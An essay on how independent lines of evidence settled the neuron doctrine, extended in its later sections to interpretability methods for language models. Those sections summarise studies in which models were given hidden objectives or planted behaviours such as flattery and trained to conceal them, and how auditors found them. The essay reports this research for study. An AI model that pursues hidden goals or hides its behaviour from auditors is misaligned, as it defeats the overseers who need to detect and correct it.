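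The observers had influenced one another as well. Bethe (1903), in *Allgemeine Anatomie und Physiologie des Nervensystems*, recalled that Apáthy's paper had caused a lively stir among neurologists about five years earlier. Its readers knew what to look for and had reason to think neurofibrils mattered. The crab experiment avoided the microscope's blur, but it tested whether impulses need cell bodies, so it could not make up for the faults of the stains.

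Much of what these men saw was nevertheless real. Neurofibrils exist, impulses can bypass the cell body, and Held was probably right that the line he saw in young tissue was not visible in adults. The neuronists were sometimes too quick to dismiss such findings. In the late 1890s, Held and Leopold Auerbach drew the motor cells of the spinal cord as densely covered with axon endings. Cajal's silver stain showed far fewer endings, and neuronists came to regard the dense covering as an artifact of tissue preparation. Parker (2018), in *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience*, describes this as a common response to results that conflict with an accepted theory.

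Electron microscopists found in the 1950s that the covering really is that dense. The silver had stained only endings that contain a ring of neurofibrils, and it showed almost none in the cerebral cortex. Cajal was right that a gap exists between the axon and the next cell, but the ring stops short of the axon's edge, so much of the space he saw in these slides was the unstained rim of the axon.

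## How independent the lines of evidence were

Apáthy, Bethe and Held agreed partly because the same blur in the microscope could mislead all three. The evidence for separate cells needs the same scrutiny. By 1952 supporters of the neuron doctrine could cite about eleven kinds of observation. Their combined strength depends on what each was evidence for and on whether one fault could have produced several of them.

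### What each line supported

| Line of evidence | Claim it bears on | What it assumes | What a reticularist could still say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free endings with the Golgi stain | Structure | The black stops where the cell stops | Silver never enters the last thin thread |
| The same endings with methylene blue | Structure | A different dye would show what silver misses | Neither dye shows a thread too thin for the microscope |
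| No clear fusions with neurofibril stains | Structure | Fused cells would share neurofibrils | The softer substance fuses and the neurofibrils stop short |
| Free tips in embryos and cultures | Development | Cells that grow separately stay separate | The tips fuse on arrival |
| Regrowth of cut nerves from the stump | Development | Regrowth repeats the original growth | The stump is still attached to a net |
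| Degeneration limited to the injured neuron | Nutrition | Nourishment would pass through a fused junction | Each cell body feeds only its own axon |
| Dying endings on healthy cells | Nutrition, and partly structure | The stain would show any harm to the receiving cell | Each cell body feeds only its own axon, and a broken thread leaves no visible trace |
| The usual direction of impulses | Function | Shape shows which process is the axon | Impulses would take the same route through fused cells |
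| One-way conduction, delay and summation in reflexes | Function | A continuous path would conduct like a nerve trunk | The net has special regions that conduct differently |
| Loewi's two frog hearts | Function | Nerve cells act on one another as a nerve acts on the heart | Nobody thought heart muscle was part of the net |
| Recordings from inside motor cells | Function, and partly structure | A bridge would carry enough current to detect | The bridge is too thin for that |

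Only five of the eleven lines of evidence bear much on whether a physical gap exists: the three kinds of stain, the dying endings and the recordings. The other six mainly support the claims that nerve cells originate separately, are nourished separately or conduct in one direction. A continuous net could produce the same results if it formed late enough or conducted badly enough at its junctions.

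People who accepted one claim did not always accept the next. Nansen looked for fusions and found none, yet Golgi recalled that Nansen considered the network of fibers, not the cells, the true organ of nervous activity.

### An invented example

Suppose five lines of evidence each have a 0.9 chance of favoring separate cells if the cells are separate, and a 0.3 chance if they are fused. Each line then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. If the lines can go wrong only for unrelated reasons, five favorable results have a combined ratio of 3⁵ = 243. An anatomist who started with even odds would then be 99.6 percent sure that the cells were separate.

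Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance, under either hypothesis, of a shared flaw that makes all five lines favor separate cells whatever the truth is. The chance of five favorable results becomes:

- if the cells are separate, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9⁵ = 0.631
- if the cells are fused, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3⁵ = 0.102

The likelihood ratio drops from 243 to about 6, and the anatomist who started with even odds ends up only 86 percent sure. The drop is so large because the flaw raises the chance that fused cells would give five favorable results from about 1 in 410 to about 1 in 10.

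A sixth favorable line open to the same flaw would lower the ratio slightly, to 5.7. Sound methods sometimes give wrong results, so perfect agreement among many of them starts to suggest the flaw. A sixth favorable line that could not have the flaw would triple the ratio to about 18.5. Showing that the flaw was absent would restore the full 243.

The example may also overstate the evidence by counting all five lines toward the same claim. If three of them concern growth and nutrition, and are just as probable when cells fuse late as when they never fuse, only two are evidence of a gap between cells. Their combined ratio is 9, even if they share no flaw.

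### When varied evidence helps

Philosophers of science call a result robust if several different methods support it. Golgi applied a similar standard to the neuron doctrine. He described the various methods for studying the inside of nerve cells as "many roads converging towards the same end" that had not yet met, and he refused to use them for or against the doctrine. This was sensible, but he did not apply the same standard to his own theory of a nerve network, for which his evidence came almost entirely from the black reaction.

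Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, discussed using several methods to "triangulate" on one result. He argued that if each of n methods has a chance p of misleading us, and they fail independently, the chance that all of them mislead us is pⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows. With five methods and a 0.3 chance of failure for each, this gives the once in 410 tries of the example above. Wimsatt also saw that methods could share a failure, and called the resulting misleading agreement "pseudorobustness".

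Independent lines of evidence can still be correlated, because good methods should agree when they detect something real. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who analyzed this kind of evidence with probability theory, give a medical example. Bacteria in the blood cause both internal bleeding and inflammation of the lymph system, so the two symptoms tend to occur together. But once a doctor knows whether the patient has the infection, finding one symptom does not change the chance of finding the other.

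Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, show that likelihood ratios multiply if the results are independent in this sense both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Using different instruments or materials does not guarantee this. They imagine a murder in which half the suspects come from La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60 percent are blond and 60 percent have type A blood, compared with 40 percent of the others for each trait. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Either clue alone favors La Jolla by 3 to 2. But only 20 percent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 percent of the others, so the two clues together favor an outsider by 2 to 1. They admit the case is contrived, and nothing in the argument over nerve cells was this perverse. But it shows that a difference in laboratory methods is not enough to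 justify multiplying the ratios.

For nerve cells, the hardest thing to establish is that the lines of evidence would be independent if the cells were not separate. Fused cells could form many kinds of net. Suppose the net forms only when growing axons arrive, and each cell body feeds only its own axon. Harrison would still have seen free tips in his cultures, and Hoff would still have seen endings die on healthy cells. This one kind of net would explain both results, even though their animals and procedures had almost nothing in common. Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues more generally that evidence is rarely independent if the hypothesis is false, because some other explanation may account for several results at once.

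Schupbach therefore proposes that we instead ask whether a new method can rule out an explanation that the earlier methods left open. His main example is the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw grains of pollen jiggling in water. Brown first thought the motion was peculiar to that plant's pollen, until he saw it in other plants. He then ruled out a vital force by seeing the same motion in powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. His experiments were nearly identical, and the same microscope or water could have misled him in all of them, but each change still ruled out a rival explanation. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, questions how far Schupbach's account works for theoretical models, but the evidence about nerve cells came from observation and experiment.

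By this test, the evidence was better than a simple count of shared assumptions suggests. Methylene blue showed that the baskets around Purkinje cells were not an artifact of silver staining. Harrison's cultures in clotted lymph showed that fibers could form without bridges already present in the embryo. The dying endings ruled out a net in which neighboring cells keep one another's fibers alive. But none of these methods could rule out a bridge that formed late and was too thin to see.

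### The flaws they really shared

The resolution limit was the most serious shared flaw. All three kinds of stain and the experiments on dying endings relied on a light microscope to show where a fiber stopped, so none of them could have revealed a very thin thread. Harrison's cultures avoided the problem because he only had to see fibers lengthen, and Sherrington's reflex measurements did not depend on a microscope.

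Anatomists in the early years also relied heavily on one stain. According to DeFelipe, studies with the Golgi method made up the core of Waldeyer's 1891 review. If silver regularly failed to enter the last stretch of an axon, Kölliker, Cajal and others would all see the same false ending, even on different slides.

Repetition made the evidence look even broader. Nearly every textbook reproduced Cajal's version of the baskets, which Golgi called "a kind of anatomical gospel" that served physiologists' interpretations. He made this complaint in a 1902 letter to the physiologist Luigi Luciani, which Berlucchi (2007) describes in *Riflessioni sull'incontro mancato della neuroistologia di Golgi e Cajal con la neurofisiologia*. Golgi was wrong about the baskets, but he was right that copying a drawing into more textbooks adds no new evidence.

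Training could have the same effect. Giuseppe Moruzzi, a twenty-year-old student who later became a distinguished physiologist, studied the cerebellum with both Golgi's and Cajal's methods at the anatomy institute in Parma. The institute's director, Antonio Pensa, had been Golgi's pupil, and he guided the work and made the drawings. Moruzzi concluded that the baskets could not possibly be endings and instead connected two layers of the cerebellum, as Golgi had said. Using both methods did not keep him from reaching his teacher's view. Cajal's pupils had the same reason to see what their own teacher saw, so counting each pupil's observations as independent evidence would overstate the case for free endings.

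Some of the apparent agreement among reticularists was also between teachers and their students. Pensa was more cautious than most. He believed in both synapses and a diffuse network, but accepted that even the best slides could not show whether the network's fibers were continuous or only touched.

### Cajal's neglect of physiology

Cajal made little use of physiology, the one large body of evidence that did not depend on stains. He knew the physiologist Sherrington, who had arranged the invitation for Cajal's 1894 lecture to the Royal Society and put him up at his home in London. Yet Cajal seldom cited Sherrington's work, and not always favorably. His last defense of the neuron doctrine, in 1933, does not mention the contributions of Sherrington or any other physiologist, and Berlucchi found the word "synapse" in it only once, with no emphasis.

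Cajal's neglect of reflexes made the two lines only slightly more independent. He could not have adjusted his anatomy to match reflexes he ignored, but the dates already rule out borrowing, since he drew his main conclusion in 1888, nine years before Sherrington named the synapse. By the time he could have read Sherrington, he was already committed to separate cells, and ignoring physiology did not make him a more neutral observer of his slides.

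Sherrington relied on the anatomists more than they relied on him. He freely credited Cajal and took the separation of nerve cells largely from anatomical work. Agnati and colleagues present him as accepting Cajal's proposal on the basis of his own experiments, but the sentence they quote from him begins with "if". He was working out what would follow if the cells did not run together. Counting Cajal's free endings and Sherrington's surface of separation as separate pieces of evidence would therefore count part of the anatomy twice.

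The time Sherrington measured for a dog's leg to respond did not depend on whether the experimenter believed in separate cells. Luciani wrote in 1923 that physiologists had built up their knowledge of the nervous system independently of the prevailing ideas about its fine structure. The measurements were therefore good independent evidence of how impulses behave at junctions, but weaker evidence that the junctions contain a gap, so Berlucchi goes too far in calling them formidable support for the neuron theory.

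Luciani argued from facts about sensation, without relying on stains or reflexes. He was at first mildly sympathetic to Golgi, but came to think that a diffuse network conflicted with these well-established facts. People can tell a touch at one point on the skin from a touch at another, and it is hard to see how the brain could do this if every impulse spread through a network in all directions. Golgi had a partial answer, because he allowed that most fibers from one part of the body go to a particular territory in the brain, with looser connections elsewhere. Luciani's argument is therefore strong against a network that conducts freely, but weak against one in which signals fade as they spread.

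Like Cajal, Golgi neglected physiological evidence. He thought that sharply defined areas for sensation and movement in the brain could have given the neuron theory indirect support, but he believed later research had blurred the boundaries. In general he trusted physiological results less than well-stained slides. This neglect mattered because independent evidence is useful only if someone applies it to the disputed point. Cajal spent decades trying to rule out faults in one stain by using another, but he left out physiological evidence, which could not share those faults.

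### The case in 1891, 1906 and 1952

In 1891 the evidence had not yet proved the neuron doctrine. Anatomists had good reason to think that an axon grows from one cell, but almost everything they knew about whether adult cells stay separate came from stained slides. A careful reader of Waldeyer could reasonably have thought that separate cells were more likely than not.

By 1906, work on cut nerves had made the evidence for separate origin much stronger, and studies of degeneration and reflexes had added support for the claims about nutrition and function. The evidence on fusion had improved less, because it still came from stained slides, which Cajal and Held interpreted differently. Later opinion can easily color accounts of that year. Bock describes the reticular theory as going out of favor when Golgi gave his Nobel lecture, but Golgi said the neuron doctrine was going out of favor. Golgi's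 rejection of the whole doctrine was already hard to defend, though his doubt about whether adult cells stay separate was still defensible.

The evidence was very different by 1952. Harrison's cultures and the experiments on dying endings had ruled out several kinds of net, and the recordings from inhibited motor cells counted against an open bridge. The recordings came from living cells and needed no stain, so they did not share the main flaws of the anatomical work.

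A supporter of fusion could still propose that a very thin thread connected the cells. A thread 50 nanometers wide has only 1/400 of the cross-section of an axon branch 1 micrometer wide. It could be too thin to see under a light microscope, and might carry too little current for an electrode to detect and too little nourishment to keep a dying nerve ending alive. This one assumption would explain the results from the stains, the recordings and the degeneration experiments. But such a thread could not make distant cells act as a group, which Golgi needed it to do. By 1952, people could still defend physical continuity at the junctions physiologists had studied, but only by giving up most of the reasons it had mattered.

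### What the electron microscope confirmed

Between 1954 and 1956 electron microscopists saw the boundary between nerve cells. An electron beam has a far shorter wavelength than light, so the microscopes of the time could separate points a few nanometers apart. In 1955 Sanford Palay and George Palade published a clear picture of an axon ending on a nerve cell in the abducens nucleus, a group of motor cells that controls one eye muscle. Each cell had its own membrane, and a gap of about 20 nanometers separated the two membranes. The axon ending contained many small round sacs, now called synaptic vesicles, which store the chemical that the ending releases.

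Nansen had argued against fusion between nerve cells because he had failed to find any. Electron microscopy made this a good argument, because it could show even thin fusions. If nerve cells were normally connected by fusion, the first well-preserved junctions should have shown it. Instead, they showed two complete membranes.

A single electron micrograph could miss a thread joining two nerve cells, because it shows a section only about 50 nanometers thick, and an ending 2 micrometers wide would fill about forty such sections. But if the cells were broadly fused, the fusion could not plausibly have gone unseen at one junction after another.

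A more serious worry was that the fixative might have created the gap between nerve cells by pulling apart cells that were joined in life. During the same years, biologists using electron microscopes reported a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Stegenga and Menon recount that researchers saw it after fixing the cells in several ways, with both light and electron microscopes, and apparently even in living bacteria. Most scientists later concluded that preparing the samples had created it.

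The gap has held up better because microscopists still found it after they switched from osmium and permanganate to aldehydes, which are very different fixatives. It also fits the recordings from living cats, which involved no fixative. The gap's exact width might depend on how the tissue was prepared, but the electrical evidence had already led physiologists to expect two separate membranes.

The philosopher Robert Hudson thinks agreement among methods matters less than people suppose. According to a review of his book *Seeing Things*, he thinks the problem lies in the notion of independence. He argues that scientists gave up the mesosome because they came to trust one method more than the others, not because many methods agreed. The end of the dispute over nerve cells partly supports him. After seventy years of indirect evidence, a single instrument, the electron microscope, did more to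 settle the structural question than all the stains together, because it could resolve the gap between cells. But the indirect evidence was useful because it gave microscopists a reason to believe that the gap in their pictures was real.

Electron microscope images of the boundary between nerve cells changed few minds about the neuron doctrine. By 1955 most neuroscientists already believed that nerve cells were separate, and the images mainly removed a doubt that few of them still took seriously. This fits Parker's argument that new tools in neuroscience have mostly answered questions within accepted theories and have rarely overturned one.

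### What it left alone

A picture of an adult junction shows that two cells are separate, but not that each grew from one embryonic cell, keeps its own fibers alive or works as a unit. The electron microscope therefore confirmed only the structural claim of the neuron doctrine, and the other claims still depended on the older experiments.

The same pictures also showed that some neuronists had made a mistake. John Young was among those who had dismissed Held's and Auerbach's densely covered motor cells as artifacts. In 1956 he and Ralph Wyckoff published electron micrographs showing that the covering was real.

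The evidence also came at first from only a few parts of the nervous system. The cerebral cortex, where Cajal had found connections hardest to follow, remained almost unknown until 1959. George Gray, at University College London, chose to study it partly because fixatives soaked into tissue slowly and the cortex lies at the brain's surface, where they could reach it easily. He found that axons form synapses on the dendritic spines that Golgi and Kölliker had once taken for silver crystals. He also saw dense material in the gap, and at the damaged edges of his samples the two sides of a synapse often stayed stuck together after the cells had burst. In a passage quoted in *Circuits and Synapses*, Cajal had suggested that "a granular cement, or special conducting substance" might hold nerve cells in close contact. Cajal's guess about the cement was good, but chemicals released by the axon carry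 most signals across the gap.

Later microscopists found connections that did not fit the law of dynamic polarization. Michael Kidd, who worked in the same laboratory as Gray, saw that dendrites of amacrine cells in the retina formed synapses on other dendrites, and Gray saw axons ending on other axons. These cells were separate, so the pictures supported the neuron doctrine's claim about structure but weakened its usual account of function.

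Some researchers have since tried to rehabilitate Golgi by pointing out that nerve cells can affect one another through chemicals that spread through the surrounding fluid, and that some pass electric current directly through special junctions. Berlucchi replies that neither is Golgi's network, which required axons to fuse. Chemical spread needs no fusion, and the electrical junctions he discusses connect cell bodies or dendrites. He is right about Golgi's particular network. But the channels in an electrical junction let small molecules pass between cells, so the contents of some neighboring nerve cells are not completely separate, even though each cell keeps its own membrane.

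Guillery argues that much of what the neuron doctrine adds to the cell theory can no longer be defended. In his earlier review, he notes that the doctrine was once a powerful tool for analyzing the nervous system, but that neuroscience teachers now seldom use it.

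## Three disputes about artificial networks studied with several methods

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. The networks discussed here are language models or similar networks. They pass words or game moves through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Unlike Cajal and Golgi, researchers studying these networks face no resolution limit, but they disagree about what the activations represent and whether a network uses everything an observer can find in them.

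### Five methods and their usual failures

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) sort interpretability methods into those that only observe a network and those that change something inside it to see what happens. They note that researchers often combine several methods.

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that encode grammatical properties their task does not require. A probe can also fail because the researcher looked for the wrong property.

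A single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard form:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂h + b₂

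Here x is the list of activations, h is the strength of each feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term penalizes a poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features. The formula does not refer to how the original network computes its answers. Cirillo and colleagues warn that the dictionary may not contain the concept a researcher is looking for, and two autoencoders may also divide the same activations differently.

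Ablation switches off part of a network by setting its activations to zero or to their average. Patching replaces them with activations from a different input. Cirillo and colleagues took a network that had correctly identified the sound of rain and inserted activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner into an early layer, and the network then answered "vacuum cleaner". Ablation can make an important part look unimportant because other parts compensate for its loss. Hu and colleagues compare this to zebra finches, which stop singing normally when an experimenter briefly silences one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. Patching results can depend on which replacement input researchers choose and how they measure the effect.

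Steering adds a chosen vector v to a network's activations, so that x becomes x + αv, where α sets the strength. It can produce behavior the network would not otherwise show. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) steered language models toward honesty and found that the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

Researchers can also compare a network with an earlier version of itself, an untrained network, or networks trained from different random starting points. The differences they find may be side effects of the training procedure.

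### Whether a network trained on Othello represents the board

A language model might produce sensible text by keeping track of the situation the text describes, or only by learning which words tend to follow which. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied this with the board game Othello, where the situation is easy to check. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change color.

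Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million random legal games. Its only input was the list of moves, without the rules or a board. Training reduced the share of its top next-move predictions that were illegal from 93.29 percent to 0.01 percent. Memory could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

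They then trained probes to read the state of each tile (black, white or empty) from the activations. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activations, misclassified at least 20 percent of tiles in every layer. That was not much better than its error rate on an untrained network, which was at least 27 percent. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small network, misclassified only 1.7 percent of tiles in the best layer. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

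The control with an untrained network makes it less likely that the flexible nonlinear probe computed the board itself from traces of the moves. An untrained network also preserves those traces, yet the probe still got about 25 percent of tiles wrong there.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network but instead labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours").

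| Probe | Labels | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels worked because the players alternate. To determine a disc's color, a probe has to combine whether the disc is "mine" with whose turn it is. A nonlinear probe can do this, but the weighted sum in a linear probe cannot. The 75 percent score fits this explanation well. About half the tiles are empty on average over a game, so a linear probe that identified empty tiles but was at chance on disc color would be right about 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 percent of the time.

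So Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the board, but wrong that the representation has to be nonlinear. The results from the two kinds of probe seemed to conflict because the researchers described the board in terms that did not match the network's representation.

Neither probe could show that the network uses the board to choose moves. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for one tile changed, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as a mistake. Judged against the altered board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes without the edit and 0.12 with it. The edit worked even better on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Nanda and colleagues got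 about the same result by simply adding a "mine" or "yours" vector to the activations in each layer, which reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10.

This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal representation of the board. The interventions were not independent of the probes, because both groups used their probes to decide how to change the activations. But the groups changed only the probe's reading of a tile, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. That should not have happened if the probe had picked up something the network does not use. The result also held for boards that cannot arise in legal play, which makes it hard to explain as a memory of similar games.

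Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information from earlier moves to later ones. Nanda and colleagues also found that some of them attend only to every other move. They could see this pattern without a probe, and it makes sense if the network tracks "mine" and "yours".

But the network does not seem to rely on the board alone. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, few tiles are empty and most of those are legal moves, so the network may use a shortcut. Changing the board representation still changed its predictions at that stage, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a shortcut. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a procedure in which the network first updates the board and then predicts legal moves.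 That is a reasonable account of the early game, but it leaves out the possible shortcut later on.

Later studies mostly supported the claim that such networks represent the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies of 90.8 to 99.5 percent for linear probes with the new labels. These almost match the figures from Nanda and colleagues, but they come from the same method, so they mainly rule out a simple mistake. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models and report up to 99 percent accuracy with an unsupervised method of matching the models' features to the board. This makes it unlikely that the board representation is a quirk of one network, though such accuracy does not show that the models use the representation.

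Agreement between methods therefore settled the main question. Two probes agreeing would not have been enough, because they use the same activations, much as the silver stain and methylene blue both depended on a light microscope. The interventions could have failed even if both probes were accurate.

### Whether sparse autoencoder features are a network's real units

Researchers had an obvious candidate for what the Othello network should represent. They usually have no such candidate for a language model, so they use sparse autoencoders to look for features. An autoencoder trained on a language model might produce one feature that responds to legal language and another that responds to capital letters. These features are not necessarily the model's natural units in the way that cells are units of the nervous system.

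In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that the features found by sparse autoencoders are not canonical units of analysis. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the main finding of Leask's group was that the features change with the size of the dictionary and that researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that even autoencoders trained on the same model and data can learn substantially different features if they start from different random numbers.

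The Othello network is a useful check because researchers know what at least some of its units should be. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) cites a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which, according to its title, sparse autoencoders found only 9 of 180 board-state features. Probes and interventions had already shown that the network represents and uses the board state. Aizi's result is a warning that an autoencoder can miss most of what matters, although other designs might do better.

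In another 2025 paper, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing about language, yet automated methods produced plausible descriptions of their features. A plausible description can therefore be weak evidence that a model has learned anything, with a likelihood ratio close to 1 in the terms used earlier for nerve cells.

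Gerasimov and colleagues studied which features are reproducible. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting points. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They represented each feature as a direction in the space of activations and counted two features as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, which means an angle of about 46 degrees or less. This standard is demanding in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular, though it would be fairly loose in ordinary space.

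About 52 percent of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs. About 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing a few stable features damaged the reconstruction, and the model's predictions from it, much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

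Individual unstable features rarely came back, but they lay in roughly the same region of the activation space each time. A grid that runs north and east and one turned by 30 degrees have different axes, but both can describe locations in the same field. Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features are like these axes, with each autoencoder using a different set for the same region.

They tested whether this could happen by generating artificial activations from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in generic directions in a 32-dimensional space, while the other 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that the proposed mechanism can produce instability, but not that it accounts for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

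The region is also broad, since the unstable features spread over an effective 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions. A randomly chosen region of that size would also capture much of their variation. The better evidence is that the main directions from one run fit a second run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 as a control, most of the stable features disappeared, although the descriptions could still score well. Reproducibility therefore reflects something the model learned.

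Even so, the 96 autoencoders all used the same method. If its bias toward few active features distorts the activations in a consistent way, every run can reproduce the distortion. Stability also depends on the autoencoder's design. With an older type, 81 percent of features were stable and almost none were unstable, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. Being more repeatable does not make its features more real. Because all 96 dictionaries in the main experiment were the same size, their agreement does not rebut Leask's point that features change with size.

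Comparing methods did settle a narrower question by showing that a single dictionary does not give a unique list of a network's units. The stable features and shared regions are better candidates, but researchers have not established that the network computes with them as units. To establish this, they would need tests like the Othello interventions, in which changing a feature produces a specific result that the proposed account predicts.

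### Finding an objective that researchers had planted

In both of these disputes, researchers were trying to find out what a network had learned. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic instead gave a language model a hidden objective, trained it to conceal that objective, and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. Sheshadri and colleagues, who include Marks, report that three of the four teams succeeded.

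This was a fair test because only the organizers knew the answer. But four teams examining one model are too few to show which kind of access an auditor needs. If each team had an even chance of success, at least three of the four would still succeed about 31 percent of the time.

It is also hard to credit any one method. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, emphasize that teams identified the objective by inspecting sparse autoencoder features, but this was only one of several techniques used in the audit. Others needed no access to activations. In one, an auditor makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information the model was trained to withhold. But in a separate 2025 game, auditors who had access only to models' inputs and outputs could not identify the ones that underperformed on tests of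 their abilities.

AuditBench made it possible to repeat such audits on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation, each in four versions of a 70-billion-weight language model, making 56 models in all. Half the models learned their behavior from sample conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to the behavior, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

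Another language model acted as the auditor. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made 16 attempts at each combination of target and tool, and an attempt counted as successful if any of its ten final guesses was right.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0 percent without using the target's internals. Tools that used the target's activations helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. With the stronger concealment training, these tools made the auditor slightly worse on average. Steering toward honesty reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 percent because the false admissions led the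 auditor to investigate faults that did not exist.

Sometimes very different tools led to the same correct answer. One model opposed AI regulation, and the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting. It succeeded 8 times with sparse autoencoders and 15 times with text continuation. It succeeded 14 times with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. These three tools may not have confirmed the answer independently. The model had learned the behavior from documents that described it, and such training can leave a trace that makes the subject easy to find both in the activations and in the text the model writes. A model that acquired the behavior in another way might not have this trace.

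To examine this problem, Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 small language models to each show one of three harmless habits, such as favoring Italian food or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They adjusted the seven training methods they used so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. If only the strength of the habit mattered, these models should have been about equally easy to audit. Instead, success varied widely with the training method, and the ranking of the methods often changed with the habit, the auditing tool or the underlying model.

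They also trained new models on answers written by the originals. An auditor using activation oracles identified the habit in 41.1 percent of attempts on the originals but only 16.3 percent on these copies, although the copies showed the habit about as often as the originals did. The drop was similar for steering and for two methods that translate activations into likely words, on the copies tested with them.

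The tools' success on the originals was therefore less independent than it seemed, because all four worked from the difference between a model's activations and those of the version it started from. They can all find a trace that training leaves unusually clear in that difference, and all miss a faint one. Their agreement is good evidence that the trace exists, but weak evidence that they would find a habit that arose in ordinary training. Auditors of a new commercial model may also not have a suitable earlier version to compare it with, and the tools generally did worse without one.

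The researchers already knew what was in each of these models, so they did not need agreement between tools to settle it. They could therefore measure how often each tool was right, as historians could later judge the nerve stains by electron microscopy. But AuditBench gave the auditor only one extra tool at a time, so its results do not show how much more often the auditor is right when two tools agree.

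The training can also make a habit harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues with the logit lens, one of the two methods that translate activations into words. The logit lens tended to reveal the habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. The models differed in other ways too, so lost knowledge may not be why the habit was harder to find. But when a tool fails to find a planted habit, it may have failed because the training that planted the habit damaged the model.

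## Whether agreement among interpretability methods can settle a dispute

Interpretability researchers can collect most of the kinds of evidence that anatomists and physiologists had about nerve cells, and they can check their methods in ways that nobody could in 1900. But while electron microscopy eventually settled whether nerve cells were separate, a better instrument may never settle which description of a network is right, because researchers can already read every weight.

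### Counterparts to the evidence about nerve cells

Training is the obvious counterpart of embryonic development. Wilhelm His had to treat different embryos as stages of one process, but researchers can save copies of a single network, called checkpoints, throughout its training. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, did this with a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The network quickly got its training examples right, but its accuracy on new examples jumped from chance to perfect only much later. The checkpoints' weights showed that the network kept reorganizing after the jump, and that the frequencies of the waves it used to represent numbers settled only near the end of training.

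The accuracy scores alone would not have shown this. But evidence from checkpoints has the same weakness as evidence from embryos, because a mechanism that forms early in training may no longer be used by the end.

Ablation is only partly like cutting a nerve. When a cut nerve fiber degenerated, the damage stopped on its own, and where it stopped was evidence of where the cell ended. Ablating part of a network causes no such spreading damage. The researcher chooses the part's boundaries before removing it, so an ablation can show that the part mattered but not that it was a natural unit.

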